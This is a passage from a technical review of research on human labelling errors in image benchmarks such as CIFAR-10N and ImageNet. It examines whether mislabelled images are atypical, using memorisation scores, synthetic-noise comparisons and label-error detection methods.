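Here βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ covers the annotator's lasting habits and skill, and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise, such as tiredness or distraction. The sum of these terms determines the probability of a correct label. Separating lasting habits from momentary noise requires the same people to label the same items more than once, which did not happen in CIFAR-10N.

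Chew and colleagues tested the framework on text. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later they reviewed the labels and the reasons given for them. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the log-odds of an error had a standard deviation of 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across occasions. Items accounted for about 80% of the combined variance. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, although this is partly circular because the researchers used the annotators' answers to decide which items were ambiguous.

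Counting only the labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes changed the result. Differences between items almost disappeared, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the standard deviation between annotators rose to 1.19. Much of the items' apparent difficulty was therefore disagreement about the right answer.

This supports the idea that errors depend on the item, but it provides little evidence about atypical images. The study had only four annotators and did not measure how rare each item was. An image could have a high βⱼ because it is unusual or because it is a common kind that fits two classes, and the framework does not distinguish these cases.

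### Human errors compared with matched synthetic errors

Wei and colleagues also tested whether human errors depend on more than an image's class. They used a network trained on the true labels to divide each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar images, then compared how often workers gave each wrong label in each group. The rates differed between groups far more than class-dependent noise could explain (*p* ≈ 10⁻³⁶). In CIFAR-100N they found a clear difference for only about half of the classes. The groups are large, averaging 1,000 images in CIFAR-10, so the test shows that some kinds of image are mislabelled more often than others, but it doesn't show that these are the rare kinds.

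They then created synthetic errors with the same class-to-class rates. If workers had labelled 5% of cats "dog", the synthetic version would also label 5% of cats "dog", but would choose the cats at random. Any difference in the results must come from which images within each class have the wrong labels. They trained the same type of network on both versions by the standard method, with these results on correctly labelled test images:

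| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N Random 1 | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

Human errors did much more harm on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the difference was within the variation between training runs. Wei and colleagues say the gap arises because people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images, and networks overfit to these errors more easily. They report that networks "memorise" more training images under human errors, but they count an image as memorised whenever the network gives some class a probability above 95%. This is not label memorisation, because the network might make the same confident mistake without training on that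 image.

The gap between human and synthetic errors is about the size we would expect if the human errors fell on isolated, rare images. We can estimate the losses from Feldman's Zipf example with ten classes, using a network that fits the given label of every singleton but recovers the true labels of all the more common images. With 9% of labels wrong, its accuracy would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if the errors were spread evenly, and by 4.2 points if they were all on singletons. The measured losses for the Aggregate set were 0.8 points with synthetic errors and 5.2 with human ones.

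However, the gap would also appear if workers gave the same wrong label to many similar images, as with the older-looking sports cars. Another of Wei and colleagues' results suggests that most mislabelled images resemble others in the training set. They trained networks with DivideMix, which identifies suspicious labels and treats those images as unlabelled. It reached 95.0% accuracy with the Aggregate labels and 92.6% with the Worst set, compared with 95.4% with the true labels. If most errors were on images with nothing similar in the training set, no method should be able to recover so much of the lost accuracy. But DivideMix also uses two networks and heavier data augmentation, which may help it recognise rare images from more general features.

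Gu and colleagues trained networks to act as annotators, so that the errors depended on the image, and compared the resulting labels with the human labels in CIFAR-10H. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the distance was 0.180 at the lowest noise level, compared with 0.196 for class-dependent noise and 0.207 for uniform noise. Making the errors depend on the image therefore brought them only slightly closer to human labelling. The researchers had also increased the share of errors in CIFAR-10H to match their simulations, so the comparison was not with the original human labels.

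### Error rates in standard benchmarks

Northcutt and colleagues searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. They compared each label with the predictions of a model that had not been trained on it, and flagged the labels that the predictions most strongly contradicted. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged image, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them confirmed it.

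| Dataset | Labels flagged and checked | Confirmed as wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

The average error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3%. These figures are lower limits, because reviewers checked only the labels that the models flagged. To estimate the missed errors, experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images and found problems with 16% of them. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the true ImageNet rate closer to 20% than to 6%.

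More than half of the problems among the unflagged images were cases where the given label and another were both valid. Without these cases, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9% for ImageNet, which is closer to the roughly 12% that Volkov and colleagues found in their recount. About a third of the wrong labels in that recount were on images that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Guo compared this recount with an earlier one and found that the two gave the same verdict on the label, right or wrong, for only 86% of images.

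Searching for labels that differ from a network's predictions also affects which errors turn up. It easily finds an ordinary crab labelled "lobster", because the network confidently predicts "crab", but it misses errors that the network repeats. In Guo's tests, a typical ImageNet classifier predicted the same wrong label as the dataset for roughly 47% of the mislabelled validation images, so a search using that classifier would miss all of these. The method also flags unusual images with correct labels, such as the view from the cockpit. Workers confirmed the original label for 46% of the ImageNet images that Northcutt and colleagues had flagged.

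A fair test of whether atypical images are more likely to be mislabelled needs a measure of atypicality that does not depend on the disputed label. Guo found that 61% of the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Treating those failures as a sign of atypicality could overstate the support for Feldman's assumption, because a wrong label alone can put a typical image in this group, just as it can give a typical image a high memorisation score.

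## Are mislabelled images more atypical? The evidence from memorisation scores

Paleka and Sanyal used memorisation scores to test whether people mislabel atypical images more often. The images that CIFAR-10N annotators mislabelled had higher scores on average than CIFAR-10 images in general. But a memorisation score applies to an image paired with a particular label, and each of these images has two labels, the original one and the annotators' wrong one. The meaning of the result depends on which label was used for the scores.

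### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling errors damage a network's robustness less than uniform noise does. To explain why, they compared the average memorisation score of the mislabelled images in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with the average for the whole class. The mislabelled images were those with wrong labels in the majority-vote set, about 9% of the total.

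Keeping the classes separate was sensible. Cats, for instance, may be harder than trucks for both people and networks to classify. If so, pooling the classes could produce higher scores for mislabelled images even if annotators made their mistakes at random within each class.

In the chart, mislabelled images have higher memorisation scores. A high score indicates that an image is "unique in the training data", so it probably lies in the long tail. The argument is that images in the long tail are therefore more likely to be mislabelled, which the paper presents as support for a hypothesis it shares with Feldman. Later summaries are less cautious. Paleka and Sanyal's poster states that human label noise "concentrates on the long-tail of data", and their workshop abstract says that real-world noise accumulates there.

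Atypical images can have a higher rate of label errors even if most errors are on typical images. Suppose every image has a memorisation score of either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.1 for all images and 0.3 for the mislabelled ones. If 9% of all labels are wrong, 27% of the high-scoring images and 7% of the low-scoring ones are mislabelled. High-scoring images are almost four times as likely to be mislabelled, but 70% of the errors are on low-scoring images.

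These figures are invented because the paper doesn't give the averages as numbers. Its chart's scale runs from 0 to 0.4, so none of the averages can be much higher than 0.4.

### Which labels the scores refer to

The paper, poster and abstract do not specify whether the scores are for the original labels or the annotators' labels.

If the scores are for the annotators' labels, the result follows largely from the definition of the score. A network would rarely predict a wrong label, such as "deer" for the horse, unless it had trained on the image with that label. Wrong labels would therefore tend to score higher than correct ones, whichever images were mislabelled.

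A wrong label is enough to make a training example stand out, even if the image itself is ordinary. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) measures how much each example adds to the Fisher rank, which roughly counts the independent directions in which training examples push a network's weights. In networks trained on the CIFAR-10N Worst labels, mislabelled images made up 94.4% of the 100 examples that added most to the rank, but only 39.7% of all the examples tested. The pattern was much the same when the researchers flipped labels artificially, and there is no reason to expect those errors to fall on unusual images. The CIFAR-10N result therefore doesn't show that people tend to mislabel unusual images.

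If Paleka and Sanyal scored the original labels instead, their result is more informative, because the annotators' mistakes could not have affected the scores. Higher scores for mislabelled images would then mean that networks are more likely to misclassify these images than others when they haven't trained on them, so people and networks would, to some extent, make mistakes on the same images.

The chart's scale suggests that they did use the original labels. Suppose the scores were for the annotators' labels, and the networks fitted nearly all of them. For the averages to be below 0.5, networks trained without a mislabelled image would have to predict the annotators' particular wrong label more than half of the time. That seems too often, given how many CIFAR-10N errors appear to come from hurried work. (Paleka and Sanyal loosely describe the score as an increase in loss. If they computed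 it that way, the networks would have to give the wrong label a typical probability of more than 60%, which is even less plausible.)

With the original labels, the same arithmetic counts against the claim that errors are concentrated in the tail. An average score below 0.5 means networks trained without a mislabelled image still predict its true label more than half the time, so most mislabelled images would be fairly easy to classify from the rest of the data. The chart would support the claim that people mislabel hard images more often, but not Feldman's assumption that only relatively atypical images are mislabelled.

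Errors in the original labels may also exaggerate the difference. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found several mislabelled images in the original CIFAR-10 training set. If CIFAR-10N workers gave such an image its correct class, their answer would be counted as an error because it differs from the original label. The image would also have a high memorisation score, because the original label is wrong.

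Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in 0.54% of the CIFAR-10 test labels. If the training set has the same error rate and the workers corrected every error, genuinely mislabelled images make up about 6% of the supposedly mislabelled ones. With memorisation scores of around 0.9, they would add about 0.05 to that group's average. That is small compared with 0.4, but the average for all CIFAR-10 images is probably only about 0.07 to 0.1, judging by the gap between training and test accuracy.

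A less serious flaw in the comparison is that the average for "all images" includes the mislabelled ones, which makes it slightly higher than the average for correctly labelled images. Paleka and Sanyal's result therefore slightly understates the difference. In the invented example above, comparing mislabelled images with correctly labelled ones would widen the difference from 0.20 to 0.22.

### Hard to predict, but not necessarily rare

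Even with the original labels, an image can have a high score without being rare. Suppose CIFAR-10 contained 200 photographs of small dark shapes against the sky, half of them birds and half aeroplanes, and neither people nor networks could tell which were which. A network trained without one of these images would predict its label about half of the time. If a network trained with the image fitted its label, the score would be about 0.5. Annotators would also mislabel about half of these images. The group would therefore have high scores and many labelling errors without being rare.

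*APEX* (2026) cites work by D'souza and colleagues that describes this difference in terms of uncertainty. More data can reduce uncertainty about an atypical but valid example, but not uncertainty caused by noise. Ten more photographs of owls from below would help a network classify the next one, whereas 200 more dark shapes against the sky would not help it tell birds from aeroplanes.

Evidence that high-scoring examples are atypical was originally informal, since Feldman and Zhang relied on looking at the images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) added a numerical check, using film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The researchers ranked the reviews by a score similar to Feldman and Zhang's, then calculated what percentage of the phrases in each review were positive:

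| Reviews | Labelled negative | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 10% | 35.8% | 74.0% |
| All | 23.2% | 86.4% |
| Least memorised 10% | 14.9% | 94.5% |

The most memorised negative reviews contained more than twice as much praise as the least memorised ones, and the most memorised positive reviews contained about five times as much criticism, if we count every phrase that is not positive as critical. This confirms that highly memorised examples are unusual for their labels. But an enthusiastic review mislabelled "negative" would also look very unusual on this measure, and so would a mixed review. The problem is the same as with the crab among the lobsters, because the check measures how well an example fits its label and not how rare the example is.

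### Human errors that networks learn from other images

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) specify in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* that they scored the annotators' answers in the CIFAR-10N Random 1 set, about 17% of which are wrong. They chose this set because, of the three Random sets, it showed the largest accuracy gap between networks trained on human errors and networks trained on matched synthetic errors.

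To save computation, they scored only a subset of the labels, half of them wrong and half correct. They trained 1,500 ResNet-34 networks, each on all the other images plus a random 70% of this subset. About 1,050 networks therefore trained on each scored example and about 450 did not, so each score has a standard error of at most 0.03. They then repeated the procedure with the matched synthetic errors, which fall on random images within each class.

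Wrong labels generally had higher scores than correct ones in both versions. The synthetic result is a useful control for Paleka and Sanyal's test. If wrong labels score higher even when assigned to random images, then a higher score for human errors, calculated with the annotators' labels, would not show that people mislabel atypical images.

Lim and colleagues found that low scores were more common among synthetic errors than human ones. They had expected the opposite, because human errors follow patterns that a network might learn without memorising individual labels. To explain this result, they plotted the inclusion and exclusion probabilities separately.

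Many synthetic errors had low scores because both probabilities were low: the networks did not predict these labels even after training on them. Human errors more often had two high probabilities, so the networks predicted the wrong label whether or not they had trained on that image. Lim and colleagues' original expectation was therefore partly right, since networks did learn some human errors from other images. But human errors did not score lower overall, because the networks never fitted so many of the synthetic errors.

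The networks in this experiment therefore did not interpolate. If they had fitted every label, all the inclusion probabilities would have been close to 1. The synthetic errors they failed to fit would have had very high scores, because their exclusion probabilities were low. Human errors would probably have had the lower average score, as Lim and colleagues first expected. The finding that human errors score higher than synthetic ones may therefore not hold for networks that interpolate, which are the ones Feldman's theory is meant to explain.

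The method of leaving out examples may also have hidden some of the learning from other images. If the subset included all 8,600 or so wrong labels, each network trained on about 6,000 of them and nearly 39,000 correct ones, so about 13% of its training labels were wrong, instead of 17%. A group of similar images with the same wrong label would on average have lost 30% of its members, while the correctly labelled images around it lost only about 6%. This would make the wrong label harder to predict for a left-out image.

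Lim and colleagues then looked at the human errors with both probabilities above 0.6. They placed the CIFAR-10 images on a two-dimensional map according to their features in CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. These errors formed tight groups inside the region of their true class, most clearly among the deer and the cats. The wrong label tended to be the class with the nearest region on the map. For example, one group of deer was often labelled "horse", and a group of aeroplanes was often labelled "ship" or "bird".

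The researchers note that the animals in their deer examples look like moose, and suggest that the original labels may be wrong or that the images do not belong in the dataset. A moose is a kind of deer, so the original label is defensible, but moose may well be a rare subpopulation of the deer class. Someone with two minutes to label ten tiny pictures could easily mistake a moose for a horse.

A network trained without a particular moose might label it "horse" for at least two reasons. Annotators may have labelled other moose "horse", so that the network learned the mistake from them. Or the moose may look like correctly labelled horses, and then the network would make the same mistake even if every training label were right. The groups on the map fit the first explanation, but similar-looking deer would also appear close together under the second. Training another set of networks on the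 original labels would help to tell the two explanations apart. If those networks predicted "deer" for the moose they had not trained on, the annotators' consistent errors would be the cause.

The paper does not report how many human errors were above the 0.6 threshold, or test statistically whether they were more clustered than other images. It shows that a network can predict some human errors without memorising them, but not what proportion.

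### When a whole rare group has the wrong label

Consistent errors create a problem for any test based on memorisation scores, because an image can be both atypical and mislabelled without being memorised. Suppose the deer class contains *k* similar photographs of moose, and annotators have labelled *w* of them "horse" and the rest "deer". As in Liu's analysis of repeated examples, assume that a network which has not trained on one of the photographs predicts each label as often as it occurs among the others. If it always fits the labels it trains on, the memorisation scores are

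score of a wrong label = (*k* − *w*)/(*k* − 1), and

score of a correct label = *w*/(*k* − 1).

With ten photographs of moose, this gives:

| Moose labelled "horse" | Score of each "horse" label | Score of each "deer" label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | – |

When only one of the ten labels is wrong, the network has to memorise it. When eight are wrong, the network learns the mistake from the group and has to memorise the two correct labels instead. When all ten are wrong, the network has nothing to memorise, even though every image is mislabelled and unusual for its true class.

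Scoring the original labels would not reveal this group either. If all ten photographs were labelled "deer", a network trained without one of them could learn its label from the other nine, and the score would again be close to 0. A memorisation score can identify an image that resembles almost nothing else in the training set, but it can miss a rare group of ten in a class of 5,000. Paleka and Sanyal's chart could therefore understate how often people mislabel rare kinds of image.

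These errors also fall outside Feldman's explanation, which is about wrong labels that a network has to memorise. A network that learns from ten photographs that moose are horses is generalising normally from bad data. Limiting memorisation would not stop it from misclassifying most new photographs of moose.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how much similar examples lower an example's memorisation score. They trained 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. The set contained 1,000 unique records, plus 100 others that each appeared with four near-copies, in which one word or word fragment of the answer was changed. For each record, they measured how much training on it reduced the model's loss on it, on average. This is called self-influence,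 and it is the language-model version of the memorisation score.

Self-influence was 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for those with near-copies, so each copy had less effect. But the models had stored more of the repeated answers. On a scale of textual similarity from 0 to 1, their output scored 0.36 for the answers with near-copies and 0.07 for the unique ones.

Meeus and colleagues suggest looking at the influence of every training example on a given example, not just its self-influence. For the unique records, the largest influence was on average nine times the second largest, while for records with near-copies it was only 1.3 times. They also trained 1,000 image networks on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the same ratio revealed near-copies. One image had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another that looked almost the same had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

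This approach could also find groups of consistent errors. If annotators had labelled all the moose "horse", training on any one of them would make a network more likely to predict "horse" for the others. Meeus and colleagues did not look for wrong labels. The effect would probably be weaker on CIFAR-10N, because photographs of different moose are much less alike than near-copies are.

### How common consistent errors are

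Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, tested whether labelling errors cluster in CIFAR-100N, where about 40% of the labels are wrong. They took image features from SimCLR, a network trained without labels, and predicted whether each image's label was right or wrong from its 20 nearest neighbours. They were correct for about 65% of the images and would expect 50% if the errors were spread uniformly, so they conclude that the wrong labels form clusters.

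The evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests. About 60% of the labels are correct, so calling every label correct would be right about 60% of the time. Shafir and colleagues also measured accuracy on the same images they used to build the classifier. If each image counted as one of its own neighbours, that would raise the measured accuracy further.

The clusters may also be whole classes. Workers mislabelled most of the pine trees, for example, so a method could predict that a pine tree's label was probably wrong just by recognising the tree. To find consistent errors on rare kinds of image, researchers would need to repeat the test within each class.

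Lim and colleagues measured how much damage clustered errors can do. In each class, they chose several random points on the CLIP map and changed the label of every image within a fixed distance of one of them to the nearest other class. They compared this with an existing kind of synthetic noise that puts errors on images a trained network finds ambiguous. With 35% of the labels wrong and standard training, test accuracy was:

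| Dataset | Errors on ambiguous images | Errors in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.4% | 46.2% |

In the middle of a cluster, an image's nearest neighbours have the same wrong label, so the network has little evidence that the label is wrong. The random points could fall among common images as easily as rare ones, and real clusters are probably much smaller, so these figures do not measure how much harm mislabelled moose do in CIFAR-10N. But they do show that clustered errors can do a lot of harm without much memorisation.

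However, most of the errors in CIFAR-10N cannot belong to groups in which nearly every label is wrong. If they did, DivideMix could not have recovered almost all of the lost accuracy in Wei and colleagues' tests.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would measure rarity without using labels. One option is to count how many training images lie within a certain distance of each image in the feature space of a network trained without labels. This would identify a group of ten moose as rare even if all ten had the same label. The counts would depend somewhat on the network, so researchers would have to check that the results held for several networks.

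They would also need to measure ambiguity separately. Careful reviewers could do this by deciding whether each image has more than one defensible label. Disagreement among annotators is a poor measure of ambiguity because annotators also disagree when a rare image is merely hard to recognise. The researchers could then compare ordinary annotators' error rates on rare and common images of the same class, first for all images and then for those with only one defensible label.

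| Main cause of errors | Rare and common images, all | Rare and common images, one defensible label |
|---|---|---|
| Rare images are hard to recognise | More errors on rare images | More errors on rare images |
| Some images are ambiguous | More errors on rare images only if they are ambiguous more often | No difference |
| Annotators are careless | No difference | No difference |

Feldman assumes that only relatively atypical examples are mislabelled, and a difference in error rates is not enough to show this. To test it, the researchers would also have to report what share of all errors fell on rare images.

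They could then add memorisation scores by training one set of networks on the original labels and another on the annotators' labels. Scores from the first set would show which images are hard to predict when the labels are mostly right. Scores from the second would show which of the annotators' errors networks memorise and which they learn from similar images.

Much of the data for this already exists. CIFAR-10H contains about 24,000 wrong human answers for the CIFAR-10 test images, an error rate of 4.8%. Ordinary networks are not trained on the test images, so an image's exclusion probability is the share of these networks that predict its original label, and no subsampling is needed. Reviewers would only need to decide which images have more than one defensible label. For ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues have already recorded this, and roughly 4,000 of the wrong labels they found are on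 images that show something from one of the 1,000 classes.

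## Telling a mislabelled example from a rare correct one

Feldman assumes that a learning algorithm cannot identify which singletons are worth memorising. The algorithm in his model receives only points and their labels. Someone who trains a real network can also measure how quickly it learns each label, and researchers have used this to look for mislabelled examples. Their methods do well in most published tests, but those tests mainly compare wrong labels on common kinds of image with correct labels on rare kinds, and Feldman's argument does not depend on these two looking alike.

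### Early learning

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network predicted the true class of many of the mislabelled images before it memorised their wrong labels. Researchers call this first phase early learning.

In each training step, every example pushes the network towards its given label. The strength of the push depends on the gap between the label and the network's predicted probabilities. At the start these gaps are similar for all examples, so the overall direction depends mostly on which label is more common among similar examples. Correctly labelled horses far outnumber the horse labelled "deer", so the network learns to predict "horse" for all of them. The gaps for the correct labels then shrink towards zero, while the gap for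 the "deer" label grows. Eventually the wrong labels account for most of the total push, and the network fits them too.

Liu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier goes through the same two phases when the data form two tight clusters and have slightly fewer dimensions than there are training examples, so early learning doesn't require a deep network. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where a network's accuracy on the wrong labels fell at first, then rose until the network fitted them all.

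Human labelling errors seem to behave similarly. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tested this on the CIFAR-10N Worst labels. Early in training, the network's confidence usually rose fastest for the true class, even on mislabelled images.

### Rare correct labels are late too

Some methods use early learning by treating any example with a high loss as mislabelled. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks, each on the examples for which the other has a small loss. Liu and colleagues warn that such methods select the easier examples, which may not be varied enough for the network to do well on new data.

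Early learning helps with an example only if similar examples have the same label. The owl photographed from below has no similar examples, and the network may well first predict "aeroplane". The loss on this photo stays high until the network memorises it, as does the loss on the horse labelled "deer".

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) directly tested how rarity affects learning. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 broad groups of five. The researchers trained networks to predict an image's group, using 500 images from one class in each group, 250 from another, and 125, 64 and 32 from the other three. They added no wrong labels, and the networks still took longer to learn images from the smaller classes.

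Measures of uncertainty have the same weakness. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two photographs of ordinary moles, one mislabelled "melanoma" and the other correctly labelled but hard to recognise. The uncertainty of the network's predictions during training could not reliably distinguish the two.

Most papers score detectors by AUC, which can hide a failure to tell mislabelled examples from rare correct ones. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose 10% of the correctly labelled examples are rare, and a detector separates mislabelled examples perfectly from the other 90% but does no better than chance at separating them from the rare ones. Its AUC is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95.

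### The area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, replaced the loss with the margin, which is the network's output for the given label minus its largest output for any other class. (This is unrelated to Feldman's confidence margin.) They average it over the *T* passes through the data:

area under the margin = (1/*T*) × (sum of the example's margins in each pass).

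The horse labelled "deer" has a negative margin for most of training because thousands of other horses keep its "horse" output high. The owl's margin should be higher because there is no large group of similar images with a different label. In a CIFAR-10 example, dogs that were hard to learn had a positive average margin, while birds labelled "dog" had a strongly negative one.

A fixed cutoff at zero would not work, because up to 40% of the correctly labelled images in a noisy version of CIFAR-100 had negative averages. Pleiss and colleagues instead find the cutoff from deliberately mislabelled examples:

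1. Move a random sample of images into an invented extra class. For 45,000 images in ten classes, this means about 4,100 images, so that the extra class is about as large as the others.
2. Train the network, but stop before the first reduction in the learning rate, when it would start to memorise difficult labels.
3. Find the value that 99% of the images in the invented class fall below.
4. Flag every other image at or below this value.
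5. Repeat with a different sample, to check the images used in the first one.

With uniform noise, precision (the share of flagged labels that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels flagged) were both at least 90% when noise was high. The method did less well on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, when noise was low. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images reduced test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained on only the correct labels.

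The method fails when errors are consistent. Pleiss and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-10 class to the same wrong class. Because so many similar images had the same wrong label, the network gave that label a high score, and the images' margins were too high for the method to flag them. Removing the images it did flag reduced test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that such extreme cases are rare in practice, but smaller groups of consistent errors, like the mislabelled moose, should cause the same problem among similar images.

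### Giving the network more information

In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tested whether extra data would separate rare examples from mislabelled ones. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 60% of the examples were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% had shuffled labels. In one version, the atypical images were those with the lowest consistency scores. In the other, they were randomly chosen images that appeared once, while the typical images appeared twice.

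The researchers ranked the examples by the probability the network gave their labels. Without extra data, the atypical and mislabelled examples overlapped heavily, and the overlap grew during training. When the researchers added randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, the atypical examples rose in the ranking, while the mislabelled ones stayed near the bottom until late in training. The two groups separated best when, after three passes through the training data, the researchers altered only the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities.

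Better separation did not always produce a better network. On the consistency-score version of CIFAR-10, altering only the doubtful images gave a test accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 77.0% for altering every image. On CIFAR-100, altering only the doubtful images gave a lower accuracy than altering every image, 56.4% compared with 60.4%.

Flipped and cropped copies of the owl act like extra owls with the same label. Copies of the mislabelled horse don't help, because the labels on all the other horses still contradict theirs. But copies of an owl mislabelled "aeroplane" would reinforce the wrong label just as they would a correct one. D'souza and colleagues didn't test this, because they chose the images to mislabel from outside the atypical group.

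Maini, Garg and colleagues divided the training set in half, trained a network on the first half until it fitted every label, and then continued training it on the second half only. The second-split forgetting time of an example from the first half is the number of passes through the second half after which the network never again predicts the example's label. If a horse in the first half is mislabelled "deer", the network soon forgets that label because the second half contains many correctly labelled horses. The network should remember the label of a rare, correctly labelled example for longer because few images in the second half contradict it.

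They flipped 10% of the labels at random and compared this measure with two based on the first half: how long the network took to learn an example, and in how many passes it classified the example correctly.

| Dataset | Learning time (AUC) | Passes correct (AUC) | Forgetting time (AUC) | Learning and forgetting combined (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
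| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The paper states that forgetting time outperforms the alternatives on every dataset, but its results contradict this. Counting correct passes works better on CIFAR-100, and the network's total confidence during the first half scores 0.947 on CIFAR-10. The combined measure is the best or joint best on every dataset.

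Forgetting time seems less affected by rarity. In the test with unequal class sizes, it hardly depended on class size. However, even the smallest classes had about 16 images in each half, so training on the second half reinforced what the network had learned about them from the first. A singleton would have no similar image in the second half to reinforce it.

Maini and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which the first half of the data contains one rare example and one mislabelled one. They prove that, at some point during training on the second half, the model has forgotten the wrong label but not the rare example. With unlimited training it forgets both, so the method works only if forgetting is measured at the right time. The method also depends on the learning rate, because the model may forget nothing if the rate is low enough. The mislabelled examples in both the proof and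 the accompanying simulation belong to common groups.

Another of their experiments shows how the method can go wrong. They trained a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 horses from aeroplanes, and among the first images it forgot were horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones. These images were correctly labelled but looked like the opposite class. The researchers present this as a way to discover that a network relies on backgrounds. The result also suggests that a network would quickly forget an owl that looks like an aeroplane.

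They then removed different groups of CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network. Removing the images that were slowest to learn reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, which fits Feldman's claim that such images are useful. Removing the images the network forgot first reduced accuracy less than random removal, and improved it when the data contained wrong labels.

### Comparing examples with known types

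Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, introduced MAP-D, a method that sorts examples into several types. They built probe sets of 250 examples each: typical images, atypical images, images with random labels, images with added visual noise, pure noise with random labels, and images from outside the dataset. They recorded the loss of each probe after every pass through the data. To classify a new example, MAP-D finds the 20 probes with the most similar loss histories and picks the most common type among them.

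On ImageNet, MAP-D correctly identified the type of about 82% of held-out probes when choosing among the four most easily separated types, and about 78% when choosing among all six. Random guessing would get 25% and 17%. The method therefore uses more than the loss at a single moment, the signal high-loss filters rely on.

The types are less distinct than they appear from these figures. Siddiqui and colleagues chose the atypical probes by their low consistency scores, and the lowest-scoring images in a dataset include mislabelled and ambiguous ones. When they applied MAP-D to the rest of ImageNet, the images it classified as randomly labelled included real labelling errors, but also artistic pictures and scenes with several objects, some of which had defensible labels.

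### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Detectors now find randomly flipped labels fairly reliably, but human labelling errors remain much harder to find. *LiLAW* (2025) reports that, with half of the CIFAR-100 labels flipped, the area under the margin detected the flipped labels with an AUC of about 0.97 after three passes through the data.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a rule that compares an image's given label with its closest alternative. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong human labels name another class in the same broad group, such as one kind of tree in place of another. After 40 passes, the rule found 28% of these same-group errors and 54% of the others, or about 45% overall. With a different network, it found 18% and 38% respectively. Detectors miss most of the same-group errors, which are the ones we would expect people to make on images they can't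 quite recognise.

Other recent detectors flag examples with unusual features. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) takes a network's internal representation of each image, removes some of the noise from it, and uses a Gaussian model to flag outliers. It finds more wrong labels than confident learning, an established method based on predicted probabilities. But a rare image with the correct label may also be an outlier, so better recall alone does not show that the method can tell rare, correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones.

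*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) addresses one cause of false alarms. Models are often underconfident about small classes, which makes correct labels in those classes look suspicious. Calibration adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. In an artificial example where the minority class made up 10% of the data, the researchers flipped five labels in each class. Before calibration, the ten most suspicious examples all had minority-class labels; afterwards, they came from both classes.

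They then tested several detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, with labels generated by simple rules, such as calling a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant". The detectors removed examples from small classes disproportionately until they were calibrated, after which they removed examples from small and large classes at about the same rate. Classifiers trained on the data left after calibrated detection also had a significantly lower test loss. Most of this benefit disappeared when the data used for calibration contained similar errors.

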